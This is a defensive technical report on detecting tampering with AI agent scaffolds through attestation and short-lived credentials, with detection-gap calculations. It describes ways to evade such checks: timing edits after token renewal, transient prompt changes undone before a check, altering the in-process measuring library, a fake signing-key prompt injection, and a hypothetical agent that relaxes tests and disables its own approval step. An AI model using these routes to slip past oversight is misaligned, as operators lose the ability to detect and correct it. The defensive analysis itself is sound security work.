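# Detecting tampering with AI agent scaffolds: attestation, credential issuance and the time between checks

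## Agent scaffolds, attestation and credentials

An AI agent is a language model combined with an *agent scaffold*, software that gives the model its instructions, offers it tools such as a file reader or a web browser, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. Anyone who alters the scaffold can therefore change what the agent does without changing the model. One way to detect such changes is *attestation*, in which a computer gives another party evidence, usually signed, of what software or configuration it is running. The services that agents use, such as code hosts and databases, require a *credential*, a signed token or certificate that they accept as proof of identity or permission. Several recent designs combine the two, so that an agent gets a credential only if its scaffold matches an approved version.

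### The agent loop and the parts around it

For example, a software company might use a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any user's request, instructs it to fix failing tests and leave other code alone. It has three tools, for reading files, running the test suite, and submitting changes to the company's code repository. It also holds an access token for the repository.

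When an employee asks this repair agent to fix a broken login test, the *agent loop* starts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the employee's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running the tests. The scaffold executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model reads and changes the repository only through scaffold code.

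An attacker has at least six parts to choose from:

| Part | In the repair agent | A possible modification |
|---|---|---|
| Loop code | The program that calls the model and runs its tool calls | It also sends each file to an outside server |
| Prompt | "Fix failing tests, leave other code alone" | A new line permits changes to the login code |
| Tool description | The text from which the model learns what the test runner does | It now asks for passwords as an input |
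| Tool code | The script that submits changes | A script of the same name adds a backdoor to each change |
| Model choice | The name and version of the approved model | A retrained variant takes its place |
| Permission settings | A person approves each submission | Approval is off |

The *tool configuration* is the list of tools an agent may call, with their descriptions, their code or addresses, and their permissions.

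Authors use different terms for this layer. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first prompt and "harness" for the software that runs it afterwards. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the whole layer the harness, arguing that the two phases are not separate in practice. The whole layer matters for tampering, so "scaffold" here refers to all of it.

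A scaffold can change legitimately while it runs, so a defender has to decide which changes need approval. Bui's agent, OpenDev, rebuilds its prompt and tool descriptions whenever its list of tools changes. Codex gathers its prompt from bundled files, the user's settings and outside tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that these servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) separates capability from context. Capability covers the model, the tools and the permissions, which determine which actions are possible. These seldom change and need fresh authorization when they do. Context is the conversation, which changes with every message and is not checked.

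### Hashes and signatures

A defender needs a compact way to compare two versions of a scaffold to detect changes. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. SHA-256, a common choice in agent designs, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added to the sentence, the hash begins with ef537f25.

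Suppose the description of the repair agent's test runner reads "Runs the test suite and returns the output". If someone replaces "returns" with "uploads", about half of the hash's 256 bits flip. In attestation, such a hash is called a *measurement*, and the measurement of the approved version is the *reference value*. A mismatch between the two shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters, because correcting a spelling mistake would also flip about half the bits.

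*Data Facts* (2026), a proposal for data exchange between agents, includes a test of hash comparison. The experimenters corrupted data at rates from 1% to 50%, with 200 trials at each rate, and agents that recomputed the SHA-256 hash rejected every corrupted item. The mathematics of hashing makes that result nearly certain. Agents in the comparison group accepted data without checking hashes. For scaffolds too, the harder problem is getting someone to compare hashes at the right time.

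Equivalent configurations must also produce identical bytes, or the check raises false alarms. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a scheme for deciding which agent actions to admit, therefore converts each object to a standard text form before hashing it, so the order of the fields doesn't affect the hash. But the standard it uses, RFC 8785, preserves the order of items in a list, so a designer has to sort a tool list separately. Bolin reports that early support for MCP tools in Codex listed them in an inconsistent order. The bug only wasted computation there, but a hash of that list would have changed even though nobody had tampered with it.

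A designer also chooses what the checksum covers. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) derives an agent's checksum from its prompt, its configuration and the name, signature and description of each tool. The IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an Internet-Draft (a working document, with no standing as a standard), similarly uses a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt, the available tools and the model parameters. If an attacker replaces the script behind the repair agent's submission tool but keeps the tool's description, a hash of descriptions stays the same. Goswami's scheme has a separate checksum for the application's code, which might detect the swap. Zhou hashes a tool's source code if it is open, and only its public description if it is closed.

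A digital signature shows who approved a version, which a hash alone does not. The approver signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies this to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. The signature covers a skill's content and a manifest of its declared capabilities, and the runtime should refuse to load a skill whose manifest fails verification. The runtime also rejects an older signed manifest once it has seen a newer one. Otherwise, an attacker could bring back a flawed old version, because its signature would still be valid.

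### Attester, verifier and relying party

If a modified scaffold reports its own hash, it can simply send the old, correct value. Remote attestation gets around this by dividing the work. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, define the roles that most later designs adopt:

- The *attester* produces evidence about its own state. Here it is the computer that runs the repair agent.
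- The *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values and gives a verdict. The company's security team might run it.
- The *relying party* uses the verdict to decide what to allow. Here it is the repository's server.

The RFC divides the attester into a part that measures and a part that is measured, and requires enough isolation between them that the measured part cannot forge evidence about itself. The isolation can be as little as a separate process on the same machine, or it can be a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor-protected area that the host machine cannot read or alter.

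The verifier's result can reach relying parties in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can keep and show to relying parties more than once. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back. A stored result can go out of date, which matters for agents because their tokens work in much the same way.

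*Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes a compromised device that answers a check with a recording of its earlier, clean state. The usual countermeasure is a nonce, a random value the verifier sends with each request. The device must include the nonce in the hash it computes over its memory, so a recorded answer fails. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge two limits of nonces. A device may freshly sign an old measurement, such as one it took at startup. Its state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence. No protocol can rule out such a change, so a relying party can only decide how old a verdict it will accept.

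### Tokens, certificates and their lifetimes

The repair agent's access token is a short piece of signed text. Goswami gives a sample in the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, for a vulnerability scanner that uses the code-hosting service GitHub. It lists the issuer, the holder, the service, the permissions (to read code and write reports), the time of issue and an expiry time 300 seconds later. A server can check the signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. A certificate does a similar job for keys. An authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder between two dates.

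Most such tokens are *bearer* tokens. Goswami quotes RFC 6750's definition, under which "any party in possession of the token can use it". A thief who copies the repair agent's token can use it from another machine. More importantly here, the repair agent itself can keep using the token after being tampered with. An ordinary bearer token contains nothing about the scaffold, so if someone modifies the agent a minute after it receives its token, the repository's server still receives the same valid token. *Data Facts* lists both properties as limitations of its own JWT gateway, where a caller can reuse a token until it expires and the token is not tied to the caller's identity.

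One remedy for token theft, included in Goswami's design, is proof of possession, in which the agent also signs each request with a private key. This stops a thief who has only the token, but a modified scaffold on the original machine normally still has access to the key.

A token's *lifetime* runs from *issuance*, when an authority grants or renews it, until expiry. *Agent Control Protocol* treats a token with no expiry time as invalid. An agent with more work to do asks for a renewal, and the authority can check the scaffold again at that point. *Revocation* cancels a credential early, but it works only if someone notices a reason to revoke and the relying party learns of the revocation. A server that checks tokens without contacting anyone won't learn of it, so *Data Facts* proposes a registry of revoked tokens for a later version.

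### Tampering and prompt injection

An attacker can also misdirect an agent without modifying its scaffold. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in data the agent reads. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a malicious test that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should paste in the new one to restore the build. The new key belongs to the attacker. If the repair agent complies, its prompt, tools, loop and permissions are still as approved, so every measurement matches. In the paper's experiments, where the attacker could not modify the harness, the injected action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under ordinary permission schemes. Some of the hidden instructions were in project documentation, source code or tool output, where attestation of the scaffold would not have flagged them. Others were in instruction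 files and skill files, which a measurement may or may not cover.

Goswami's threat list has separate entries for runtime modification and prompt injection, though it classes both as "tampering". The two can be hard to separate in practice. Many coding agents automatically load an instruction file from the project they are working on. Bouras and colleagues treat that file as untrusted data because any contributor can edit it, while Gertler and colleagues count such files as part of the harness. If the measurement covers the file, every edit shows up as a mismatch, whether malicious or harmless. If the file is left out, a malicious edit is an injection that the measurement cannot detect. An injection can also lead to tampering when hidden text causes the agent to rewrite its own tool configuration.

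### Who might tamper

An outside intruder who gains control of the machine can edit files, or change the running program in memory through a debugger. An insider may not need to break in, and one who also controls the reference values can get the modified scaffold approved. A supplier can alter a tool that the company has already vetted. Gertler and colleagues describe this as a rug-pull attack, in which the tool changes but remains trusted. If the supplier signs the new version, a signature check alone will pass it.

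The agent itself is the least familiar source of tampering. Coding agents now write parts of their own scaffolds, and Gertler and colleagues describe how a series of edits could add up to a loss of control. In their example, an agent relaxes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step for that tool. No single edit has to look like a loss of control, and the agent may have permission to make some of them.

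Attestation can reveal that the repair agent's scaffold differs from the approved one, but only when a check takes place, and many designs check only when issuing a token. If someone modifies the agent just afterwards, it can keep working with a genuine token, and the change may go unnoticed until the next renewal. In this report, the *detection gap* is the time between such a change and the next renewal.

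Designers have tried four ways to detect tampering with an agent's scaffold. Goswami's scheme issues a new token only if the scaffold's current checksum matches a registered one. Zhou's scheme repeats this comparison each time the agent requests access. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the running software at regular intervals from inside a trusted execution environment. The fourth method monitors the agent between checks for *runtime indicators*, which are observable signs of a possible change, such as a call to an unregistered tool.

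## Checking the scaffold when a credential is issued

An agent has to return to the issuing authority each time its credential expires, so issuance is a natural time to check the scaffold. If the repair agent's token lasts 300 seconds, an hour's work requires about a dozen tokens, and the authority can demand a new measurement for each. An attacker can silence an alarm and carry on, but gains little by switching off this check, because a scaffold that stops reporting its measurement gets no new token and loses access when the old one expires.

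Checking the scaffold at issuance also means that only the authority needs the reference values. A company's agents may use dozens of services, few of them equipped to judge a scaffold, and each service can verify a signature and an expiry time as before. Goswami designed the tokens in Agentic JWT so that a server that doesn't understand the new fields can ignore them and treat the token as an ordinary one.

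Many companies already run systems of this kind for other software. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in the Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, point out that identity systems for programs commonly assess a program before giving it a credential, and they treat an AI agent as one more program. When the draft's editors presented it at the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a meeting of the working group on workload identity, Pieter Kasselman argued that AI is software and that nobody has to start from scratch. Two co-editors posted links in the meeting chat to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges an identity from its own platform for a token that another service accepts. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of identity professionals, likewise argues that the components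 existed and only a framework to connect them was missing.

### Agentic JWT, from registration to token

OAuth 2.0, the standard under which services issue most such tokens, treats an application as a single client. Goswami objects that an application may contain several agents that need different permissions. The Agentic JWT prototype patches vulnerable software packages using four agents: a supervisor that directs the others, a planner, a classifier and a patcher. The patcher needs permission to write to the repository, while the supervisor calls no outside service. Under ordinary OAuth, all four might share one credential. Agentic JWT gives each agent its own identity, derived from that agent's scaffold.

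Registration comes first. The operator registers the application, and a client library, which Goswami calls the shim, computes a checksum of the application's code. The authority stores this checksum with a new client ID and the permissions it grants. The operator then registers each agent by sending its prompt template, configuration and tool details. The authority computes a checksum from these and stores it as the agent's reference value, along with a public key for that agent. It refuses to register two agents with the same checksum. The operator can also register workflows, which are approved sequences of steps for the agents.

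Suppose that the repair agent, registered in this way, wants to submit a fix:

1. The agent's call to the repository goes through the client library, which inspects the running program to work out which agent is calling.
2. The library sends the agent's checksum to the authority, with the application's own credentials and the current workflow step.
3. The authority compares the checksum with the reference value. It also checks that the workflow permits this step and that the chain of agents behind the request is intact.
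4. If everything matches, the authority signs a token that contains the agent's checksum, its version number, the workflow step and the chain of delegation.
5. The client signs the request to the repository with the agent's private key, and the repository's server checks the signature against the agent's public key.

Each agent has its own key because the agents share a process. If the planner obtained the patcher's token, it would still need the patcher's key to use it. The token also includes the checksum, so a service can tell which approved version received the token. If a security team later found a flaw in version 2.1.0, its servers could refuse every token issued to that version. The checksum doesn't reveal the prompt, because reversing the hash is impractical.

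The authority compares checksums only when the library requests a token. Goswami's implementation can cache tokens to save time, depending on the operator's policy and the expiry time, and calls that use a cached token skip the comparison. One-time tokens would force a comparison on every call, but the library would have to contact the authority each time.

Operators also have to register an agent again whenever its prompt, tools or configuration change. A deployment pipeline can do this automatically for changes that the company makes itself. For prompts and tools that come from MCP servers, Goswami notes that the authority would need its own integration with MCP. (Placeholders in a prompt, which fill with new text at run time, raise a separate problem, and the checksum covers only the template around them.)

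### Modification after registration

In T4, the threat on Goswami's list that matters most here, someone modifies an agent's prompt, tools or configuration at run time, after the agent has registered successfully. The attacker might inject code into memory, attach a debugger, or use a programming language's own features for changing objects in a running program. Goswami cites as a precedent the 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used logging library, which let attackers run their own code by getting a crafted message into a log.

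The main defence, A1, is to compare checksums before issuing a credential. For example, an intruder might add a line to the repair agent's prompt permitting changes to the login code. If the library hashes the prompt again at the next token request, the checksum no longer matches and the authority refuses to issue a new token. The agent keeps its current token until it expires.

Whether the check catches a prompt changed after startup depends on when the library computes the checksum. Goswami's description of A1 has the library compute it at the token request. But a later passage on implementation seems to describe a weaker design, in which the library computes the checksums at startup and then looks up the right one using a class or function that identifies the calling agent. An agent whose prompt changed after startup would then still present a matching checksum, and T4 would succeed. Birkholz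 and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a device freshly signs an old measurement. To avoid this, an implementer would have to make the library reread the prompt and tools at each token request.

The library runs in the same process as the application it measures, so it lacks the isolation that the RATS architecture requires. Goswami's table of components nevertheless classes the application as untrusted and the library as trusted and "tamper proof". An attacker with a debugger on the shared process can alter the library as easily as the prompt, and make it send the registered checksum even after the prompt has changed.

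A5, an optional defence, is meant to catch an altered library. The library adds a checksum of itself to its requests, and the authority compares it with the checksum of the official release. This would expose an outdated library, or a crude replacement that still reported its own checksum. A careful attacker would have the altered library send the official checksum, which the authority publishes at a standard web address so that servers can look it up.

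Checksums are also easy to copy. In Goswami's threat T1, an attacker obtains an agent's source code, perhaps by breaking into a repository, and builds a malicious agent with an identical checksum. Goswami addresses this with A4, which has the authority also demand the application's ordinary client credentials, so a checksum alone is not enough for an outsider. The per-agent key adds another obstacle. Both work well against an attacker on another machine, but an intruder inside the application's process can probably reach the credentials and the key.

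| What the attacker can do | Likely result at the next token request |
|---|---|
| Edit the prompt, tool descriptions or settings, but not the library | A fresh checksum doesn't match, and the authority refuses |
| Rebuild the agent on another machine from its source code | The checksum matches, but the attacker lacks the client credentials and the agent's key |
| Swap the script behind a tool and keep its description | The agent's checksum matches, though the application's may not |
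| Alter the client library in the running process | The library reports the registered values, and the authority issues a token |

Goswami also lists an optional TEE profile among the paper's contributions, but doesn't explain how it would work. Putting the library in a TEE would stop the intruder from rewriting it, and the hardware could sign a measurement of it. But the library would still have to read the prompt from an agent outside the TEE. A modified agent could give it a clean copy while using a different prompt, so the scaffold itself would also have to run inside the TEE.

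The published evidence doesn't settle how well the design copes with such an intruder. Goswami ran each threat against the patching application twice, first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with Agentic JWT, and reports that the new design blocked 100% of the threat requests. GitHub doesn't support the protocol, so the prototype used a proxy in front of it to check the tokens. The reported overhead is under one millisecond in the abstract and under two in the introduction. Goswami left the full results for a later journal article, so the paper doesn't break down the 100% by threat or describe how much access each simulated attacker had to the process. The June 2026 version of the IETF draft for the same protocol also refers to a companion paper for the experiments. For now, the figure suggests that the authority refuses requests when the checksum is wrong, but it doesn't show whether an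 attacker could make an altered scaffold produce the correct checksum.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

Identity systems for ordinary software avoid the self-measurement problem by having a separate component report on the software. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open standards for giving identities to *workloads*, or running programs, and SPIRE is the software that implements it most directly. As Kasselman and colleagues describe the general process in the March 2026 version of their draft, the separate component gathers facts about a workload, such as where it runs, and presents them to an issuer, which grants an identity and a credential if the facts check out.

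SPIRE does this with a small helper program on every machine. A central server first checks the machine, for example against a document that the cloud provider has signed. When a program requests an identity, the helper gets the program's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the user account, the location of the program file and, if the administrator wants it, the file's hash. The helper therefore doesn't rely on the program's description of itself. If the program runs in a container (a package that includes a program and the files it needs) managed by a system called Kubernetes, the helper can also look up the container image and the account under which the container runs. An administrator registers beforehand which facts go with which identity.

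This evidence is harder to falsify than Agentic JWT's because it comes from the operating system and the platform. An intruder who has altered the repair agent but hasn't taken over the machine can't fake it. But none of these facts is about the prompt or the tool descriptions. If the repair agent reads its prompt from a settings file outside the image, someone can rewrite that file and the agent will still get its identity. The administrator's choice of facts also matters, because a registration that lists only the Kubernetes account would give the repair agent's identity to any program running under that account.

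A company could extend SPIRE's check to the prompt and tool list by building them into the container image and registering the image by its hash. Editing the prompt would then require a new image with a new hash, and SPIRE would not issue that image an identity until somebody approved it. This seems sensible for an agent whose scaffold rarely changes. It would be less effective for an agent like Codex, whose prompt comes partly from outside the image, and it would not detect edits made to the prompt in memory after the container starts.

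### The IETF draft on agent identity

Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include AWS, Okta and OpenAI, propose a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It lists the functions that an identity system for agents has to perform and matches them to existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth, without adding a new protocol. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted their draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims and continues to develop it.

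In March 2026 the draft had a separate section on attestation, which compared attestation to the identity check a person goes through before getting an account. By July the editors had merged this section into the one on provisioning, under the broader term "posture assessment". They now describe provisioning as the point when the system confirms that an agent and its environment meet its requirements, both when it first issues a credential and when it renews one. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identity and attributes the credential contains, and how long it lasts. For instance, an authority could issue a one-hour credential to an agent with evidence from a TEE and a five-minute credential to one with only platform metadata.

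The draft leaves the choice of evidence almost entirely to the operator. Its examples include TEE evidence, software measurements, configuration state and "operator assertions", but none of these is required. A single signal may be enough for a low-risk deployment. An operator could therefore follow the draft with an authority that accepts the word of whoever runs the agent and never checks whether the prompt has changed. This flexibility lets the draft fit many platforms, but compliance with it doesn't show that anyone has measured a scaffold.

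The draft's editors say credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, but they set no maximum lifetime. They call static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many programs still use, an antipattern. They also regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. This is convenient for operators, but without revocation a company that discovers a modified agent has to wait for its token to expire. Elsewhere in the draft, they describe how services can subscribe to security alerts, and they require any service notified of a revocation to stop accepting the token. At the June meeting, Jeff Lombardo described how such an alert could also send an agent back for a new assessment before its next credential, though something other than the check at issuance would have to raise the alert.

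Songbo Bu (2026), in a reply on the working group's mailing list, quotes a review by Yaron Sheffer, who supported the draft but found several gaps in it. One concerned the language model, which Sheffer considered the part of an agent most open to prompt injection and thought should not have access to credentials. The July version prohibits that access. Bu suggested putting keys and tokens behind a separate component that receives limited requests from the agent and can refuse them under its own rules. Bu was addressing prompt injection, but the arrangement should also help against tampering. If the component ran as its own process, an intruder who had rewritten the repair agent's loop would still have to get each request past those rules. The component would also be a better place to run a measuring library than the agent's own process.

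Sheffer also noticed that the draft assesses posture only at issuance and rotation, and proposed allowing live assessment, with fresh attestation evidence attached to individual messages. The July version still ties posture assessment to issuance and renewal. At the IETF 126 meeting that month, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz presented a separate proposal for two new HTTP headers that would carry a workload's evidence and the verifier's result with a request. One participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session it arrives in, citing a known vulnerability. Reddy answered that a unique nonce ties it to the request.

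Checking a scaffold at issuance is harder when a company didn't build the agent. Sheffer doubted that the workload model suits agents that a company buys or rents, because the buyer may have little ability to attest them or control their credentials. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an Internet-Draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement that identifies the agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The customer configures its authorization server once to trust the platform's signing keys. This is workable and probably what most customers want, but it leaves the platform to detect a modified scaffold, because a valid signature identifies the agent without showing whether its prompt has changed.

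Agents on employees' own laptops are hard to check for a different reason, because a laptop usually has no Kubernetes to confirm what it runs. At the June meeting, Yaroslav Rosomakho called provisioning very dependent on the platform and suggested device-management software as a source of evidence for end users' machines. Such software can typically report whether a laptop has its security updates and an encrypted disk. These facts are useful, but they would not change if someone rewrote a coding agent's instruction file.

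OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a 2025 proposal, extends OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth. It adds fields for an agent's model, provider and attestation evidence, and an attestation endpoint, a web address for verifying that evidence. In Agentic JWT, the authority makes the comparison before it signs the token, and a service that receives the token has to rely on that earlier result. With OIDC-A's endpoint, the service can check again before it allows a risky action, such as a change to the login code, even if the token is still valid. But if the agent supplied its evidence when it got the token, the second check would return the same result, because it would still be based on the scaffold as it was then.

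## How long a modification can go undetected

If an authority checks the repair agent's scaffold only when it renews the agent's token, a modification goes undetected until the next renewal at the earliest. Suppose renewals come every T minutes and the check at each one would expose any change. A modification made u minutes after a renewal then has a detection gap of T − u minutes. The gap can't exceed T, and it averages T/2 if the modification is equally likely to happen at any moment between renewals.

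After a check fails, the attacker keeps access until the token from the previous renewal expires or someone revokes it. The *exposure time* runs from the modification until the modified agent can no longer use its credentials. Suppose the agent is checked and its token renewed every T minutes, each token lasts L minutes, where L is at least T, and the modification happens u minutes after the last renewal. Without revocation, the exposure time is L − u minutes, which averages L − T/2 and can reach L.

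For example, if tokens last 60 minutes and are renewed every 30, a modification made at a random moment goes undetected for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. The authority then refuses to issue a new token, but the old one stays valid for another 30 minutes, so the mean exposure is 45 minutes and the maximum is 60.

Checking more often shortens the gap but can lengthen the exposure, because each successful check also gives the agent a fresh token. With 60-minute tokens and a renewal every 10 minutes, the mean gap falls to 5 minutes and the mean exposure rises to 55. To reduce exposure, the authority has to issue shorter-lived tokens or revoke the current one when a check fails. If a revocation takes r minutes to reach the services, and r is less than L − T, the mean exposure is T/2 + r. In the original example, a two-minute revocation would cut the mean exposure from 45 minutes to 17.

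These averages assume the attacker modifies the scaffold at a random time. An attacker who can read the agent's token can also see when it was issued, wait for a renewal, and make the modification just afterward. A cautious designer should therefore plan for the maximums, T and L.

### Tokens in Agentic JWT and SPIRE

The sample token in Agentic JWT is valid for 300 seconds. Goswami notes that agents can make thousands of calls an hour without human oversight. At 1,000 calls an hour, an agent makes about 83 in 300 seconds. If it renews its token only on expiry, L and T are both 300 seconds, so an attacker who tampers with it at a random time gets about 42 calls on average, or about 83 if the tampering comes just after a renewal. An attacker needs only one call to submit a backdoor, though 83 may be too few to copy a large repository.

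SPIRE's default settings match the 60-minute example. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default lifetime of one hour for certificates and five minutes for JWTs. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the helper program on each machine renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime. (SPIRE calls this program an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) With L = 60 and T = 30, a modified AI agent making 1,000 calls an hour would make 750 during the mean exposure of 45 minutes.

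However, the 30 minutes is the time between renewals, and a program may not be checked at each renewal. SPIFFE describes programs that receive certificates over a connection that stays open. The helper can limit how often a program makes such requests, but it applies the limit after attesting the program, and only when the connection opens. This suggests that SPIRE attests a program when it connects and not again at each renewal. If so, an agent that stayed connected for a week could go a week without a check, and the figures above would be far too optimistic.

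### What lengthens the gap

Caching removes some of the checks that short-lived tokens would otherwise trigger. SPIRE's helper caches up to 1,000 JWTs by default, and Goswami's library has an optional cache. A cached token still expires on time, but if an operator relies on a check at every token request, T is the interval between requests that actually reach the authority.

Old evidence also lengthens the gap. If the authority accepts a measurement that is *a* minutes old, it misses any change made in those *a* minutes until the next renewal. The mean gap rises to *T*/2 + *a* and the maximum to *T* + *a*. In the weaker reading of Goswami's design, where the library computes checksums only at startup, *a* grows until the agent restarts.

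Long-lived keys are worse because an agent using one may never have to return to the authority. If the repair agent uses a static API key from a settings file, it never renews the key and so is never checked, and the formulas give no upper limit. Even tokens that expire can last a long time. Defakto, a company that sells workload identity software, gives its JWT tokens a default lifetime of 24 hours (*signing key rotation*). At 1,000 calls an hour, an attacker who tampered with the agent just after it received a token could make 24,000 calls before the token expired.

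Defakto also gives an example of slow revocation. An operator can mark a signing key as tainted, and the system then replaces the certificates that depend on it. But the program that passes JWT tokens to workloads keeps no record of them, so it can't replace them early, and they stay valid for their full lifetime. An open connection may also outlast its certificate, because a server usually checks the certificate only when the connection opens.

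The repair agent can read files and run the test suite on its own machine without a credential or any contact with the repository. If the agent requests tokens only when it needs them, a modified scaffold could plant a backdoor in local files over an afternoon without the authority checking it. Automatic token renewal would limit the time between checks, but refusing the agent a token wouldn't stop its local work.

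### Tampering that ends before the next check

An attacker may need the modification for only a few minutes. An intruder could add a line to the repair agent's prompt permitting changes to the login code, let the agent submit one backdoor, and then restore the original prompt. The measurement would then match at the next renewal. Undoing a modification before the next check is called *transient tampering*. Security researchers treat it as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a system checks something and relies on the result later.

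If checks run every T minutes, a change that starts at a random time and lasts d minutes, where d is less than T, has a d/T chance of being in place during a check. For a five-minute change and checks every 30 minutes, that chance is one in six. If an attacker makes four separate attempts at random times, the chance that at least one overlaps a check rises to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%.

An attacker who knows when the checks come can avoid them all. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that even an unpredictable schedule may not help, since malware can erase itself when it detects an incoming attestation request. Checks at issuance give the attacker even more warning if the agent requests its own tokens, because the modified scaffold then controls when the check takes place. It can restore the approved prompt, request a token,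 and reinstate the modified prompt once the token arrives.

Measuring more often leaves a device less processor time for its main work, as De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show for the small processors in sensors and meters. Measurements are sure to catch every transient change only if the time between them is shorter than the fastest attack. They assume an attack that takes 1 million processor cycles. Measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second on such a device. That leaves less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of processor time for the device's main work. Measuring at random times doesn't solve the problem, because the longest interval would still have to be shorter than the attack.

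### Attesting to the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon instead propose RATA, a scheme that records changes to a device's program memory as they happen. The verifier picks a past time, such as two hours ago, and the device has to show that its program memory has matched the approved version ever since. They call a scheme secure if an attacker who changes the memory at any point in that period has only a negligible chance of passing this test.

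In the version for devices with a reliable clock, a small hardware module monitors the signals that the processor uses to write to memory. When anything writes to program memory, the module stores the current time in a protected location. Software can read this record, but any attempt to overwrite it resets the device. The device includes the record in the memory it measures, so the attestation covers it too. The verifier then checks that the measurement matches the approved program and that the last change came before the chosen time. Malware can't hide by restoring the original program, because doing so also updates the recorded time. Someone who reprograms the device through a cable has to restart it, which updates the record as well.

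Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version uses the random value in the verifier's request. After a change to program memory, the hardware stores the random value from the next authenticated request. When a valid answer arrives, the verifier saves the arrival time and the value it had sent. If the stored value differs from the one in the previous valid answer, the memory has changed since that answer, but the verifier can't determine exactly when. The device must confirm that each request comes from the verifier, because malware could otherwise send an old value and make the record look unchanged.

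RATA needs little extra hardware. Compared with the unmodified processor, the version with a clock needs 1.4% more logic cells and 1.4% more registers, and the clockless version needs 3.8% and 4.8% more. These figures include the attestation system that RATA extends. RATA adds no running time, and it can save some when the verifier has already approved the program, because the device then only has to attest to the 32-byte record of the last change. That takes about a tenth of the time needed to measure 4 kilobytes. The team also used a model checker to confirm that the hardware design meets its formal specification, and proved that the scheme is secure if the underlying attestation system is.

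With RATA, undoing a change before the next check no longer hides it. The five-minute change that a check every 30 minutes would catch one time in six now leaves a record that the next check will find. RATA doesn't shorten the detection gap, because the verifier still can't detect a change until that check.

### Checking many devices at once

A network of devices has a second kind of gap, because its devices may be checked at different times. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a device that is infected after passing its check, while a second device is still waiting for its own. When the second device passes too, the verifier wrongly concludes that both are clean. Malware can exploit the delay by moving between devices to avoid the checks.

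The TRAIN protocol makes all the devices attest at nearly the same moment. If the devices have synchronised clocks, the request specifies when to attest. If not, each device calculates how long to wait from its position in the network, so that the devices nearest the verifier wait for the request to reach the farthest. In a worked example with a chain of 10,000 steps, each taking one millisecond, the first and last checks would be 10 seconds apart without coordination. With TRAIN, they would be about one millisecond apart because of drift in the devices' timers. This calculation assumes equal delays at every step, and the prototype had three devices. For changes between two checks on the same device, TRAIN relies on RATA or on a related design that blocks unauthorised writes altogether.

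RATA also lets a verifier cover a network without checking every device at once. Each device's response shows that it was clean over a whole period, so the verifier can look for a time that all the periods share. If there is one, no device was infected during that time.

Multi-agent applications could have the same weakness. In Goswami's patching application, the planner and the patcher may request tokens at different times, so an intruder could modify whichever agent had just passed its check. Checking both at once would make this harder but would also concentrate the load on the authority.

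### What doesn't carry over to agents

RATA depends on a strict separation between program and data. The processors it targets have a few kilobytes of program memory and can run instructions only from there, so malware has to write itself into that memory, which leaves a record. An agent's prompt and tool descriptions also determine what the agent does, but the computer treats them as data, so someone could rewrite the repair agent's prompt in memory without changing any program code. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon leave attacks on data memory to other techniques.

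Extending the record to data memory wouldn't help much, because that memory changes with every message in the agent's conversation. The parts of the scaffold a defender wants to protect may also change legitimately, as when OpenDev rebuilds its prompt for a new list of tools. A sensor's owner might update its software twice a year and can easily compare the last change with the last update. An agent's last change would often have happened a few seconds ago, and the verifier would need a record of every approved change to tell whether that one was legitimate.

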